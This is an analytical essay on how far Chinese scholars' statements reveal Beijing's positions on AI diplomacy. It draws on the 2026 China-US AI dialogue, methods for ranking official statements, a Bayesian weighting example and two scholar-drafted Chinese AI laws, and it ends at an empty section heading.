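# Chinese university scholars as a guide to Beijing's positions on AI

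## Who states China's position on AI, and who comments on it

Much of what foreigners know about Chinese thinking on artificial intelligence comes from scholars and retired officials who work at university institutes and think tanks, write in English and attend conferences abroad. Serving officials say little in public about AI diplomacy and are hard to meet. Governments, journalists and AI safety researchers outside China have to judge how much the scholars' statements reveal about the position of the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs.

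In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. On 3 September, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published proposals for that dialogue in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The article suggested that the two governments begin with "designated AI emergency contact points between relevant agencies" and let these grow into a fuller system of crisis communication. It ran in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, and CISS posted it with a Chinese translation, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026). A Western official who read it that week had to decide whether Beijing was testing an offer or Xiao was putting forward a personal idea.

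The evidence was mixed on whether Xiao was relaying official views. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that CISS has held unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, so Xiao plausibly hears some of what officials are considering. But she also wrote that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the dialogue, which would be an odd thing to include if she were speaking for officials. Four days later, the official answer to a question about the dialogue was only that the two sides were keeping in communication on AI (Li, 2026, *中美将举行人工智能对话？*).

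On 26 September, the state news agency Xinhua published the results of a summit in Washington. Under item seven of *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries set up a China–US AI Dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". An official who had ignored Xiao's article would have been less prepared for this announcement. Cabling home on 3 September that China was offering contact points would have looked prescient, though no published Chinese text supported that claim at the time. In May, Xiao had already called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI's newsletter.

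### Who can commit China

Very few people can set a Chinese position in foreign affairs. According to *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (Mokry, 2025), the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making group, decides strategic direction. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, combines what the foreign ministry, the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission (the command of the armed forces) send it.

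AI also involves the technical and economic ministries. When the two governments held their first talks on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, six Chinese bodies took part, and the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists them:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state economic planner
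- the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission

This is probably still the best short guide to the civilian side, though it now needs a large addition, the officials who handle trade. In 2024 the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania co-chaired AI talks with the United States. When the two governments discussed AI again, in New York on 20 September 2026, they did so during trade consultations, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team. The Ministry of Commerce then reported on the talks, and its spokesperson announced them as a first dialogue on AI, under the trade mechanism, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

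The foreign ministry handles some of China's AI diplomacy, but apparently another department is in charge of the newly agreed China-US AI dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The ministry does have its own Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) also reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the organization's founding agreement for the Chinese government in July 2026.

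The military is more separate still. None of the six bodies in Geneva was military, and the September 2026 summit text puts the armed forces' planned memorandum on crisis communication in a separate paragraph, after the eight numbered items. A civilian ministry's statement about AI incidents therefore does not establish what the People's Liberation Army has accepted. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *China x AI Reference list* that "even the party-state itself is not one thing".

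### What an official position looks like on paper

An authoritative statement is a text that commits the party-state. It may be a leader's speech, a ministry statement, a law or regulation, or a summit readout, which is a government's own published account of the meeting. Model laws that professors draft do not count, even if their titles sound official.

These texts differ in rank, and officials show this in how they quote them. In July 2026 Xi gave a keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he urged countries to ensure that AI is always under human control. The following month Sun Xiaobo told a meeting in Xi'an that the speech was of "paramount guiding significance", according to *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked that AI "always remains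 under human control", according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Such repetition is the usual sign of an official formula (*tifa* in Chinese), a fixed phrase that the leadership adopts and others repeat.

A readout gives one side's version, even of a joint decision. In the American readout of the September agreement, the talks are called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the next exchange is due "by November 2026". In the Chinese readout, they are called an "AI Dialogue" and the exchange is due "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages one after the other. The differences are small, but an analyst who quotes only one readout adopts that government's vocabulary.

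The larger difficulty is that the Chinese texts contain so little. On the AI part of the New York talks, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only the sentence "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Even a text from the top leadership can leave the main point open. In April 2025 Xi presided over a Politburo study session on AI, a closed meeting at which an expert lectures the leaders, and the fullest public record of it is a Xinhua report. DigiChina, a Stanford project, gathered specialists' readings of that report in Webster and Loke's *Forum*. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noticed that the leadership had for the first time called AI's risks "unprecedented" and had given safety a whole paragraph instead of the usual sentence or two, but that Xi named no technology and no scenario. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was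 struck by how closely the language followed older Party messages, with no mention of large language models or artificial general intelligence. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the paragraph on safety as a sign of imminent regulation, while Wagner and Zhou doubted that it would speed anything up. They were all working from the authoritative text, and they disagreed because it was short and general. That makes a Chinese scholar who seems to know more an attractive source.

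### The commentators and their distance from power

Mokry describes think tanks and universities as an outer ring around the decision-makers and counts 25 think tanks that work on international affairs. These belong to the Party, the military, the government, local authorities or universities.

State institutes are the closest to the government. They include the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the oldest foreign policy think tanks, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS). At Davos in January 2026, CASS scholar Zhao Hai called for official AI talks to resume. Some ministries also have their own think tanks. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is under the industry ministry, has tested AI systems for trustworthiness since about 2019.

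Among university institutes, Western readers of AI policy most often encounter Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Fudan University in Shanghai has a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, and international relations scholars at Peking University write on similar subjects. The universities are state institutions under Party control, but their scholars hold no office that would let them announce policy.

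City and provincial institutes are further from the central government. Mokry classes the Shanghai Institute for International Studies as relatively distant because it answers to local authorities and its ties to Beijing are mostly informal, though it carries out commissioned research.

A university affiliation is a poor guide to how close a former official is to the government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, is the best known of the retired diplomats who speak on AI, and some retired military officers also hold university posts. Mokry counts past service in the army, the foreign ministry or the Central Foreign Affairs Office among the signs that a scholar is close to the state. Two people at the same university may therefore differ considerably in how close they are to government decisions, though neither can commit the government. Concordia AI presented a set of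 expert views from around Trump's May visit and said that they "do not reflect official government policy, but they help shape the domestic debate".

### Why Western readers lean on them

The simplest reason is that Xiao publishes in English, which readers in Washington can read without a translator. Before the *Foreign Policy* piece, Xiao published English articles on the website China-US Focus on 2 March, 6 March and 11 May 2026.

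Access matters as much, since scholars would be much easier to invite to a discussion than members of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* points out that experts and companies kept meeting after 2024 while official AI talks stalled. The American senator Bernie Sanders publicly invited Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to discuss AI safety.

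American officials speak publicly about AI matters that Chinese officials do not discuss. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a New York audience that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to his prepared remarks as reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later attributed one sentence on AI to Xi. Readers looking for a Chinese counterpart to Bessent's speech will probably have to turn to the work of university scholars.

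Many of these contacts take place in meetings that diplomats classify by who attends. Track I talks are between governments, such as those in Geneva and New York. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. A meeting in Beijing on 12 November 2026 fits that description, although Xinhua did not use the term. The head of the Party's International Department spoke, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists government departments, think tanks and universities on the Chinese side and party representatives, strategists and business people on the American side. Track II talks include only private experts and former officials. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a round in Dubai in November 2025 with more than 30 participants, including the CISS director, Da Wei, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official.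 According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the institution's own track II talks with Tsinghua have explored issues "before governments have fully developed their positions". If that is right, a Chinese participant may be giving a view on an issue where Beijing has no policy yet.

Readers can overread a statement by a scholar or former official, treating it as the party-state's position when it is not, or underread it, dismissing it when it does carry information about official thinking or its direction. Overreading can happen even when every claim in a source is true. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, from the American AI safety institute MIRI, cites Xi's conference speech and also remarks by Xue Lan and Xiao Qian. Each may be a real signal, but because the title groups them together, a hurried reader can assume that the two professors speak for the state as Xi does. Underreading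 is harder to detect because people don't publish lists of the articles they ignored.

### Reporting, influencing, explaining

Identifying the purpose of each statement clears up some of the confusion. The speaker may be reporting an existing policy, trying to influence a future one, or explaining Chinese policy to foreigners. Mokry finds that Chinese experts simultaneously shape policy, reproduce official narratives and communicate China's positions abroad, so classifying individual statements works better than classifying speakers.

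CISS offers a clear example of reporting the official position. On 19 May 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the two leading AI powers needed to work together so that AI would contribute to "the progress of human civilization", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The CISS report of August 2026 opens with nearly the same sentence, including the quoted phrase. It conveys the official position accurately, but the ministry had already stated that position three months earlier.

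Scholars' explanations of official statements are harder to judge. Before Trump's May visit, a foreign ministry spokesperson answered a question about a possible AI dialogue by saying there was no specific information to release. An English-language commentary from Fudan University said this "restrained" answer implied that AI was a key item for both countries' diplomats. The two presidents did agree on a dialogue, so the interpretation holds up well. It was still an inference, though the commentator was better placed than most foreigners to make it.

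Xiao's 3 September article combines reporting, explanation and proposals. She is reporting when she quotes Xi's Shanghai speech, and anyone can check the quotation against his text. She is explaining when she writes that Beijing has consistently wanted technical engagement and not politicised discussion, and her account is useful but harder to verify. The contact points are her proposal to both governments, including her own. They were the part of the article that mattered most to a foreign official, but they had the least support in official texts. How far such proposals get within the Chinese system depends on the scholar's standing and on whether the leadership wants advice.

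## How analysts weigh a Chinese scholar's statement

Analysts had methods for weighing Chinese statements long before AI became a diplomatic subject. They developed most of these methods for military crises and general foreign policy, so applying them to a professor's article about AI incidents takes some adjustment.

### Ranking the speaker

The oldest approach ranks a statement by who made it. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, studied how Beijing warns other countries before it uses force. They sort authoritative statements into three columns, with the highest rank at the top:

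| Leadership statements | Official protests | *People's Daily* commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Head of a Central Committee department, or minister | Foreign ministry spokesperson's statement | Observer article |
| Provincial party chief or governor | Comment at a foreign ministry press briefing | Quasi-authoritative commentary |

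*People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, but only its editorials and "commentator articles" express the committee's views. Its signed articles and ordinary Xinhua commentary do not, so by this ranking a professor who publishes in *People's Daily* has no more authority than one who publishes in *Foreign Policy*. Mao Ning's brief answer of 8 October about the AI dialogue ranks lowest in the middle column, but it still carries more authority than either professor's article.

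China's border crisis with Vietnam shows how well the method can work. In July 1978 local Chinese officials were protesting about incidents on the border. By the autumn the foreign ministry itself was protesting, and on 10 November the *People's Daily* told Hanoi in an editorial "not to turn a deaf ear to China's warnings". In a second editorial, on 25 December, the paper told Hanoi not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. Someone who tracked the speakers' rank and the sharpness of their language would have had almost eight weeks' notice before China attacked on 17 February 1979.

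The language alone would have been a worse guide, because minor commentators use the same threatening phrases all the time. Godwin and Miller write, "It is the authority of the source, not the themes themselves, that merits attention." The same applies to AI, where a scholar can reproduce official vocabulary perfectly without gaining any authority.

The ranking works well for threats because Beijing wants its threats understood. It is less helpful on subjects where officials publish little. Before the September 2026 summit, an analyst who applied it to AI contact points would have found almost nothing to rank. Authority is also different from influence. Godwin and Miller cite the foreign relations committee of China's legislature, whose protests deserve attention as a matter of protocol even though the Party makes the policy. Some scholars, by contrast, may have a little influence but no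 authority.

RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) looks at the circumstances of a statement as well as its author. The American research organisation considers five factors: the strategic context, the content, the intended audience, the authority of the speaker and the scope, which includes whether other official outlets repeat the message. It also offers policymakers six quick questions:

- Has the foreign or defence ministry, or anyone above them, issued a warning?
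- Has China sent consistent messages through trusted intermediaries, especially former officials?
- Has it applied several rounds of non-military pressure, such as economic coercion?
- Has it moved forces closer to the area?
- Has it held military exercises nearby?
- Has it tested weapons that it would need?

RAND tried the method on Hu Xijin, then editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. In May 2021 Hu wrote on Twitter, in English, that if Australian troops fought in the Taiwan Strait, Chinese missiles would probably strike bases in Australia. Chinese-language state media did not repeat the threat widely. The defence ministry criticised Australia that month but threatened nothing. Of the method's questions, only the one about economic coercion got even a partial yes, and that coercion was over other disputes. RAND concluded that Hu was speaking for himself, which makes the tweet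 poor evidence of policy. But it also thought his threat showed that acceptable discussion in China had widened to include military conflict with Australia.

The question about former officials is the easiest of the six to apply to AI, since retired diplomats do so much of the talking. RAND looks for *consistent* messages from *trusted* intermediaries, so a single remark by a retired vice minister at a conference would not qualify. The questions about troops and weapons have no direct equivalent in AI diplomacy, though the closest would probably be administrative action, such as a ministry naming the office that will answer calls about AI incidents.

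### Four models of what scholars are doing

A ranking shows that a professor cannot commit Beijing, but not why the professor is making the statement. The political scientists Feng Huiyun and Kai He describe four possible links between Chinese scholars and policymakers, summarised in Mokry's *The construction of China's national interest* (2023). Each link suggests roughly when a scholar's idea should appear and how closely official wording should match it, but not precisely enough for a formal test.

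In the epistemic community model, scholars have influence because they belong to a recognised group of specialists. If the model is right, their ideas should appear before the official text does, in technical language shared by specialists at several institutions, often including foreign specialists. If a Chinese regulation used a term that had circulated for years at AI safety workshops, this model would be a natural explanation.

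In the free market model, scholars are like sellers of ideas, and the government picks the ones it likes. If the model is right, there should be many competing proposals, long and irregular delays before any is adopted, and a high failure rate. When the government adopts an idea, it may keep the author's own phrase. China's description of itself as a "Near-Arctic State" fits this model well. Mokry traces the phrase to Zhang Xia, a researcher at the Polar Research Institute of China, who used it in the early 2000s. It spread among academics, officials picked it up, and in 2018 the government put it in a white paper on Arctic policy. The wording is so unusual that the government is unlikely to have come up with it independently.

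In the policy signalling model, the government uses scholars to test controversial ideas. If a statement is such a test, one would expect several well-connected people to say similar things within a short period, in places where the intended audience will notice, while officials neither endorse nor reject them. An official move should follow fairly soon, or the idea should disappear. The phrase "peaceful rise" had some of these features. Zheng Bijian, a former senior official at the Party's training school for cadres, promoted it to reassure foreigners. China's leaders used it for some months in 2003 and 2004, then switched to "peaceful development".

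Under the mirroring model, academic debate reflects policy changes that are already under way, even if no public official text has announced them yet. Scholars' wording should therefore stay close to the leadership's. The obvious example is a burst of articles that all quote a recent speech by Xi.

Feng, He and their collaborators found examples of all four and judged the free market the most common. If they are right, a Chinese scholar's proposal normally leads to nothing.

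The models are hard to tell apart while events are still unfolding. A proposal that precedes an official text is compatible with three of them, and a cluster of commentary around a summit, such as the one in May 2026, may only show that journalists were calling professors. Officials and scholars also influence each other. Stevens (2024), in *Chinese Scholarly Perspectives on the US-Promoted “Indo-Pacific” Concept and Strategy*, points out that officials put out slogans partly to show scholars what they would like them to elaborate. An article that appears after the slogan but before the detailed policy can reflect the slogan and may also be a source for the policy. Wording helps more than timing in such cases, because an unusual phrase or a specific mechanism is easier to trace than a general call for cooperation.

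### Whose ideas reach official texts

For her thesis, Sabine Mokry compared about 100 official foreign policy statements with Chinese experts' publications to find out which experts' ideas later turn up in official language. She listed 168 full professors of international relations in 21 departments and scored how close each was to the party-state, based on formal ties, seats on advisory bodies, state grants, official awards and direct contact with policymakers. She then selected ten close scholars and ten distant ones, who had published 608 journal articles between 2010 and 2019, and did the same with nine think tanks. Her later book, *Chinese Scholars and Think Tanks' Constructions of China's National Interest* (2026), uses 4,000 expert publications.

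Mokry counted a case of influence only if an idea appeared first in an expert's text and then in an official one, and a close reading connected the two. In March 2019, for example, Premier Li Keqiang described the world as facing uncertainty and destabilising factors. Mokry counted an earlier Chinese article that had called growing uncertainty the main feature of international politics, but left out another that mentioned uncertainty only in a footnote about an Australian white paper.

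That rule is careful, but it cannot rule out that scholars and officials were responding to the same events. By 2018 China was in a trade war with the United States, so its premier could have seen the uncertainty without reading about it in an academic journal. The term "Near-Arctic State" is much stronger evidence of influence than the premier's reference to uncertainty.

Mokry found 36 cases in which scholars influenced official language. Two thirds involved close scholars at a time when the party-state was open to scholars' advice, and none involved distant scholars when it was closed. The other figures are less certain because the thesis is inconsistent. In its tables, distant scholars in the open period account for 25% of the cases and close scholars in the closed period for 8%, but Mokry reverses these percentages in part of the text.

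Mokry found a different pattern among think tanks. Of 85 cases, the largest share (35%) came from institutes distant from the party-state when it was open to their advice. Close institutes accounted for about the same share of cases whether it was open (22%) or not (23%).

These percentages are shares of the cases in which influence occurred, so the 67% does not mean that a close scholar's proposal has a two-in-three chance of adoption. Close scholars also wrote more, with 363 of the 608 articles. If the thesis's tables are right, they had about seven cases of influence for every hundred articles, against about four for distant scholars. That is a real difference, but a small one to base a forecast on. Experts as a whole influenced only about a quarter of the changes in official language on the two themes that Mokry examined most closely, China's role in global governance and its control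 of its region. In some cases the official text came first and the experts followed.

The think tank result depends heavily on how strongly the leadership signals that it wants outside advice. In 2015 a central guideline told government agencies to share their needs with think tanks and invite them to hearings. Although the Shanghai Institute for International Studies and the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies are both distant institutes, according to Mokry their reports gave the government reasons to push for reform of global economic governance and some detail on how to do it. Glaser and Saunders's older study, *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, similarly linked the growing influence of such institutes to Beijing's need for research as its foreign involvement expanded.

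Demand for university scholars, by contrast, fell. In December 2016 Xi tightened ideological control over universities in a speech. From that year on, international studies made up a falling share of the topics in the most prestigious state funding calls for social science, while ideological terms became much more frequent. Some scholars close to the government still got ideas through. Mokry cites Wang Yiwei of Renmin University, who argued in 2016 that China should learn from the United States and offer widely applicable solutions to international problems, and Guo Shuyong of Shanghai, who described China's growing ability to take part in global security governance. Both anticipated the global initiatives that Xi launched from 2021. These matches are looser than the one with the Arctic phrase, since many people could have wanted China to be more active.

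An analyst can first look up the scholar's ties and then ask whether Beijing currently wants advice on the subject. Fame abroad is a poor guide to those ties. Mokry puts Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua and Wang Jisi of Peking University, two of the Chinese scholars best known to foreigners, in the distant group. AI may be a partial exception to the general tightening, since the Politburo's April 2025 study session looks like a sign that Beijing wants advice on it.

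Mokry acknowledges an important limit of her research, which is that it traces official rhetoric rather than decisions. The pandemic and restrictions on foreign researchers meant she had to rely on written sources and informal conversations. Rhetoric and conduct can differ widely, as in the South China Sea, where China's official statements favour negotiation and mutual respect while it builds fortified artificial islands. Her results might therefore help someone guess whether a scholar's phrase about AI incidents will enter a white paper, but they are much less useful for predicting whether an agency will staff a contact point at night.

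### Mouthpieces or independent thinkers

Some readers would dismiss all these distinctions and treat Chinese scholars as mouthpieces, and they have a good deal of evidence. Stevens notes that journals in China typically put drafts through political review, that authors censor themselves, and that the authorities can punish a publication later if the limits change. Grants favour official concepts. Mokry also cites research showing that cases of universities dismissing or disciplining academics rose steeply from 2017. On this view, anything a professor publishes has official approval and can be taken as the official position.

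But censorship removes some ideas without determining the rest. Scholars do more than relay the official line, since their priorities do not follow it closely. Around 2018, scholars were emphasising China's control of its region, while the subject received hardly any attention in official foreign policy statements. It became prominent in those statements in 2019. Mokry also found scholars who urged colleagues to look beyond official concepts when studying Chinese diplomatic thought.

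The opposite view is that university scholars think for themselves and the leadership picks from their ideas. The usual example is Yan Xuetong, who argued between 2011 and 2013 that China should abandon its policy of avoiding alliances, directly challenging official doctrine. Stevens treats the "no limits" partnership with Russia of February 2022 as Xi's adoption of that idea. This is doubtful, because about a decade had passed and Chinese officials continued to describe the relationship as a partnership without an alliance. Yan's articles do show that a well-known professor could contradict the government on an important question, but not how many other scholars kept their views to themselves. The freedom he used also predates the tightening of 2016.

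Wu Guoguang, a political scientist at the Asia Society who wrote for *People's Daily* in the 1980s, calls the arrangement "guided autonomy", in which experts may differ on tactics but not on the Party's strategic premises. This seems closer to the evidence than either of the simpler views, and it helps a reader separate a text's premises from its tactics. In an article on AI, the premises might include the Party's leadership over the technology and China's right to develop it. Every author has to accept these, so a reader learns nothing from finding them. Scholars can disagree on tactics, such as whether to begin with contact points, joint testing or shared definitions, so a specific proposal on these may reflect the author's own judgement.

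The boundary between the two is unpublished, and it moves. Outsiders may first notice in scholars' writing that a subject has crossed it. Stevens probably overstates the case in arguing that the ideas allowed to circulate reflect the range of options before the central leadership. Publication shows that an editor or censor did not object, not that the Politburo is considering the idea. Scholars' debates can still help where official language is vague. MERICS's *Decoding Chinese concepts for the global order* uses them to find out what phrases such as "win-win cooperation" might mean.

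### Putting the evidence into numbers

The methods share a logic, which a standard formula from probability theory expresses:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement if Beijing holds the position) / P(statement if it does not)

The prior odds are the odds a reader gave, before seeing the statement, that Beijing holds a position. The fraction is how likely the scholar was to make the statement if Beijing holds that position, divided by how likely the scholar was to make it if Beijing does not. If the scholar would have made the same statement whatever Beijing thought, the fraction is 1 and the reader's odds should stay the same.

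Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing favours contact points for AI incidents, and a scholar then proposes them. (These numbers are invented.) The reader estimates a 60% chance that a scholar would propose contact points if Beijing favoured them and a 40% chance if it did not, since scholars propose many things. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by 0.6/0.4 gives odds of about 0.64, or a probability of 39%.

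Now suppose a ministry publishes the same proposal. Ministries are cautious, so the probability of such a text might be only 0.5 even if Beijing held the position. If Beijing did not hold it, the probability would be, say, 0.02, because a ministry rarely announces a position the government does not have. That low figure makes the ministry text much stronger evidence than the scholar's, and it raises the odds that Beijing holds the position to 10.7 to 1, a probability of 91%.

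An analyst who overreads the scholar's article treats it as if it were the ministry's and ends up near 91%, while one who underreads it stays at 30%. The difference between 30% and 39% will seldom justify a cable home, but it may justify preparing an answer in case the proposal comes up in a negotiation.

Official silence is also evidence, but its weight depends on how often officials normally publish. With the same invented numbers, if a ministry publishes nothing, the estimate should fall from 30% to about 18%. If ministries published a tenth as often in both situations, which is perhaps more realistic for AI diplomacy, a published text would be just as persuasive, but silence would lower the estimate only to 29%.

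Most of the methods above are ways of choosing the two probabilities. Rank matters mainly because senior officials seldom speak without backing. Proximity and demand help indicate whether a scholar is likely to know what officials want, though a scholar close to officials may also promote ideas they have not accepted. The result also depends on the claim being tested. An article in a Chinese journal can be weak evidence that Beijing holds a position but strong evidence that censors tolerate discussion of it. Many disagreements about whether a scholar's statement "means something" would probably narrow if both sides said which claim they meant.

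The formula also shows why counting scholars can mislead. If ten of them made the same proposal independently, each would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would raise the estimate from 30% to 96%. But suppose the first scholar took a phrase from Xi's speech and the other nine copied it because editors and grant committees like such phrases. The nine would repeat it whether or not Beijing held the more specific position that the reader cares about. The first article would raise the estimate to 39%, and the others would leave it there because each would multiply the odds by about 1. Even if each of the nine multiplied the odds by 1.05, the estimate would reach only about 50%.

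An analyst who has already read Xi's speech learns very little from ten articles that quote it. It would be more interesting if scholars from different institutions, who had not attended the same dialogue, arrived at the same specific mechanism in different words before any official had mentioned it. This is rare and hard to verify from abroad.

### A test case: the 2013 defence white paper

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Its defence white papers repeated this pledge from 1998 onwards, but the April 2013 paper left out the explicit promise. It said that China's missile forces would counterattack after a nuclear attack.

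James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out the omission in the *New York Times* and suggested that China might be changing its position. He added that Xi had apparently not repeated the promise in a speech to the missile forces the previous December. His inference was reasonable by the rules of source ranking, because he was reading a government document and a leader's speech, and analysts are expected to notice when a fixed phrase disappears from such texts.

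Yao Yunzhu, a major general at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, replied a few days later on the website China-US Focus that the policy had not changed. She explained that earlier white papers had covered all of China's defence policy, while this one focused on the uses of the armed forces and did not set out nuclear policy in detail. She also acknowledged that people in China were debating the pledge, partly because of American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons.

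In terms of the formula, Acton and Yao disagreed about how likely the omission was if the policy had not changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a policy change was 5%, and that a changed policy had an 80% chance of producing the omission. If an unchanged policy had only a 5% chance of producing it, the omission raises the probability of a change to 46%. If the new format made an accidental omission fairly likely, at 20%, the probability of a change rises only to 17%.

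Yao's rank did not settle the matter, because she was a serving officer at a research institution, outside the channels that Godwin and Miller list. A sceptic could say that she would have denied a change whether or not there was one. But anyone could check her explanation by comparing the title and contents of the 2013 paper with those of its predecessors, which had a different format.

On 25 April the defence ministry's spokesperson said the no-first-use policy had not changed, and the next defence white paper, in 2015, again included the explicit pledge. Yao was right about the declared policy. A reader who dismissed her as a mouthpiece would have kept the wrong impression for a few more days and missed her admission that the pledge had critics in China, whom the ministry did not mention.

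## The AI laws that Chinese law professors drafted

In May 2023, China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law, but it published no text. In August, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published its own draft, with 73 articles. A second group of scholars published a 96-article draft in March 2024. Like a real law, both drafts set fines, give developers duties and cite China's constitution in the first article. Foreign readers could soon read both in English, but they had no government draft to compare them with.

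### What the two groups proposed

Zhou Hui, deputy director of the Cyber and Information Law Research Office at CASS, led the first team. Concordia AI organised the English version, which appeared as DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). The draft law centres on a "negative list" of AI products and services that nobody could develop or offer without a government permit. Applicants would have to be organisations established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. After a preliminary check, the regulator would have 45 days to decide, or 55 with an extension. Providers of anything not on the list would only have to file information with the authorities within 10 working days of launching. A new National AI Office would take charge of AI development and management.

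The draft did not include the list itself, so nobody could tell how strict the law would be. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI and the analyst Mingli Shi both raised this problem in a DigiChina forum that August. A short list would affect little of the industry, but a long or vague one could slow it considerably.

Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, is the first of the second draft's seven authors. Five of the others work at universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank. A Shanghai law institute posted the text on its WeChat account on 16 March 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the English version as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic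 of China*.

Zhang's group replaced the negative list with a category called "critical AI". It covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large general-purpose models) above a size that the draft doesn't specify. Providers would have to register critical AI, and both providers and developers would have to assess its risks every year and name a person responsible for its safety.

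| | CASS team, version 1.0 (August 2023) | Zhang's group (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Permit for anything on the negative list, including research and development | Licence only where another law requires one |
| Regulator | New National AI Office | Existing departments, with a coordinating mechanism |
| Foundation models | Supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, and a public report every year | Duties for critical AI, above a size threshold |
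| Copyrighted training data | No specific rule | Use without permission or payment in many cases |
| Exemptions | None for research or open source | Personal use, scientific research, free and open-source AI; the Central Military Commission regulates military AI |
| Liability for harm | Developer or provider escapes it by proving it was not at fault | Provider has to prove this only for critical AI |
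| Largest fine for a company | RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue | RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's revenue |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) contrast the CASS model's "centralized, precautionary framework" with the "flexible, tiered system" of Zhang's group. Lingfeng Zhu and Yue Zhu are named on both this paper and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a later version of the CASS text, so the paper partly describes their own work.

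The drafts disagreed, so a single one was not a safe guide to Beijing's intentions. A company lawyer who had seen only the CASS text in autumn 2023 might have told clients to expect permits. By March 2024, a group with at least one author from a ministry's think tank had written a draft that didn't require them.

Many of the overlaps between the drafts are weaker evidence than they seem, because both groups probably started from China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Both drafts would fine companies up to RMB 50 million, fine responsible managers between RMB 100,000 and RMB 1 million in serious cases, and let China retaliate against countries that discriminate against it. The 2021 law contains all of these provisions.

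### What standing the drafts had

Neither draft had any standing in the legislative process, as their titles show. The CASS text is labeled an "expert suggestion draft", and CSET translates the other's label as "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". A government draft open for comment has a different label. For example, CSET's translation of official rules on AI ethics, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, has "Draft for Public Feedback" in its title.

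Smaller details also suggest that the CASS draft was not a government text. The team numbers its versions like software, with 1.1 in September 2023, 2.0 in 2024 and 3.0 in 2025. In the English translation of version 1.0, the penalty for working without a permit refers to Article 32, which deals with the public's right to ask the regulator for clarification, an error that a ministry's legal office would probably have caught.

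Still, in notes published with version 1.0, Zhou's team described the draft as a reference for legislative work. By the measures in Mokry's research, its prospects were good, because CASS is a state academy under the State Council, which had just announced that it wanted a law.

The history of the privacy law was a reason for caution. In the DigiChina forum, Webster recalled that a government office had asked a team including the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on personal information protection. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Zhou Hui's team is not known to have had even a government request.

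### What the government planned and did

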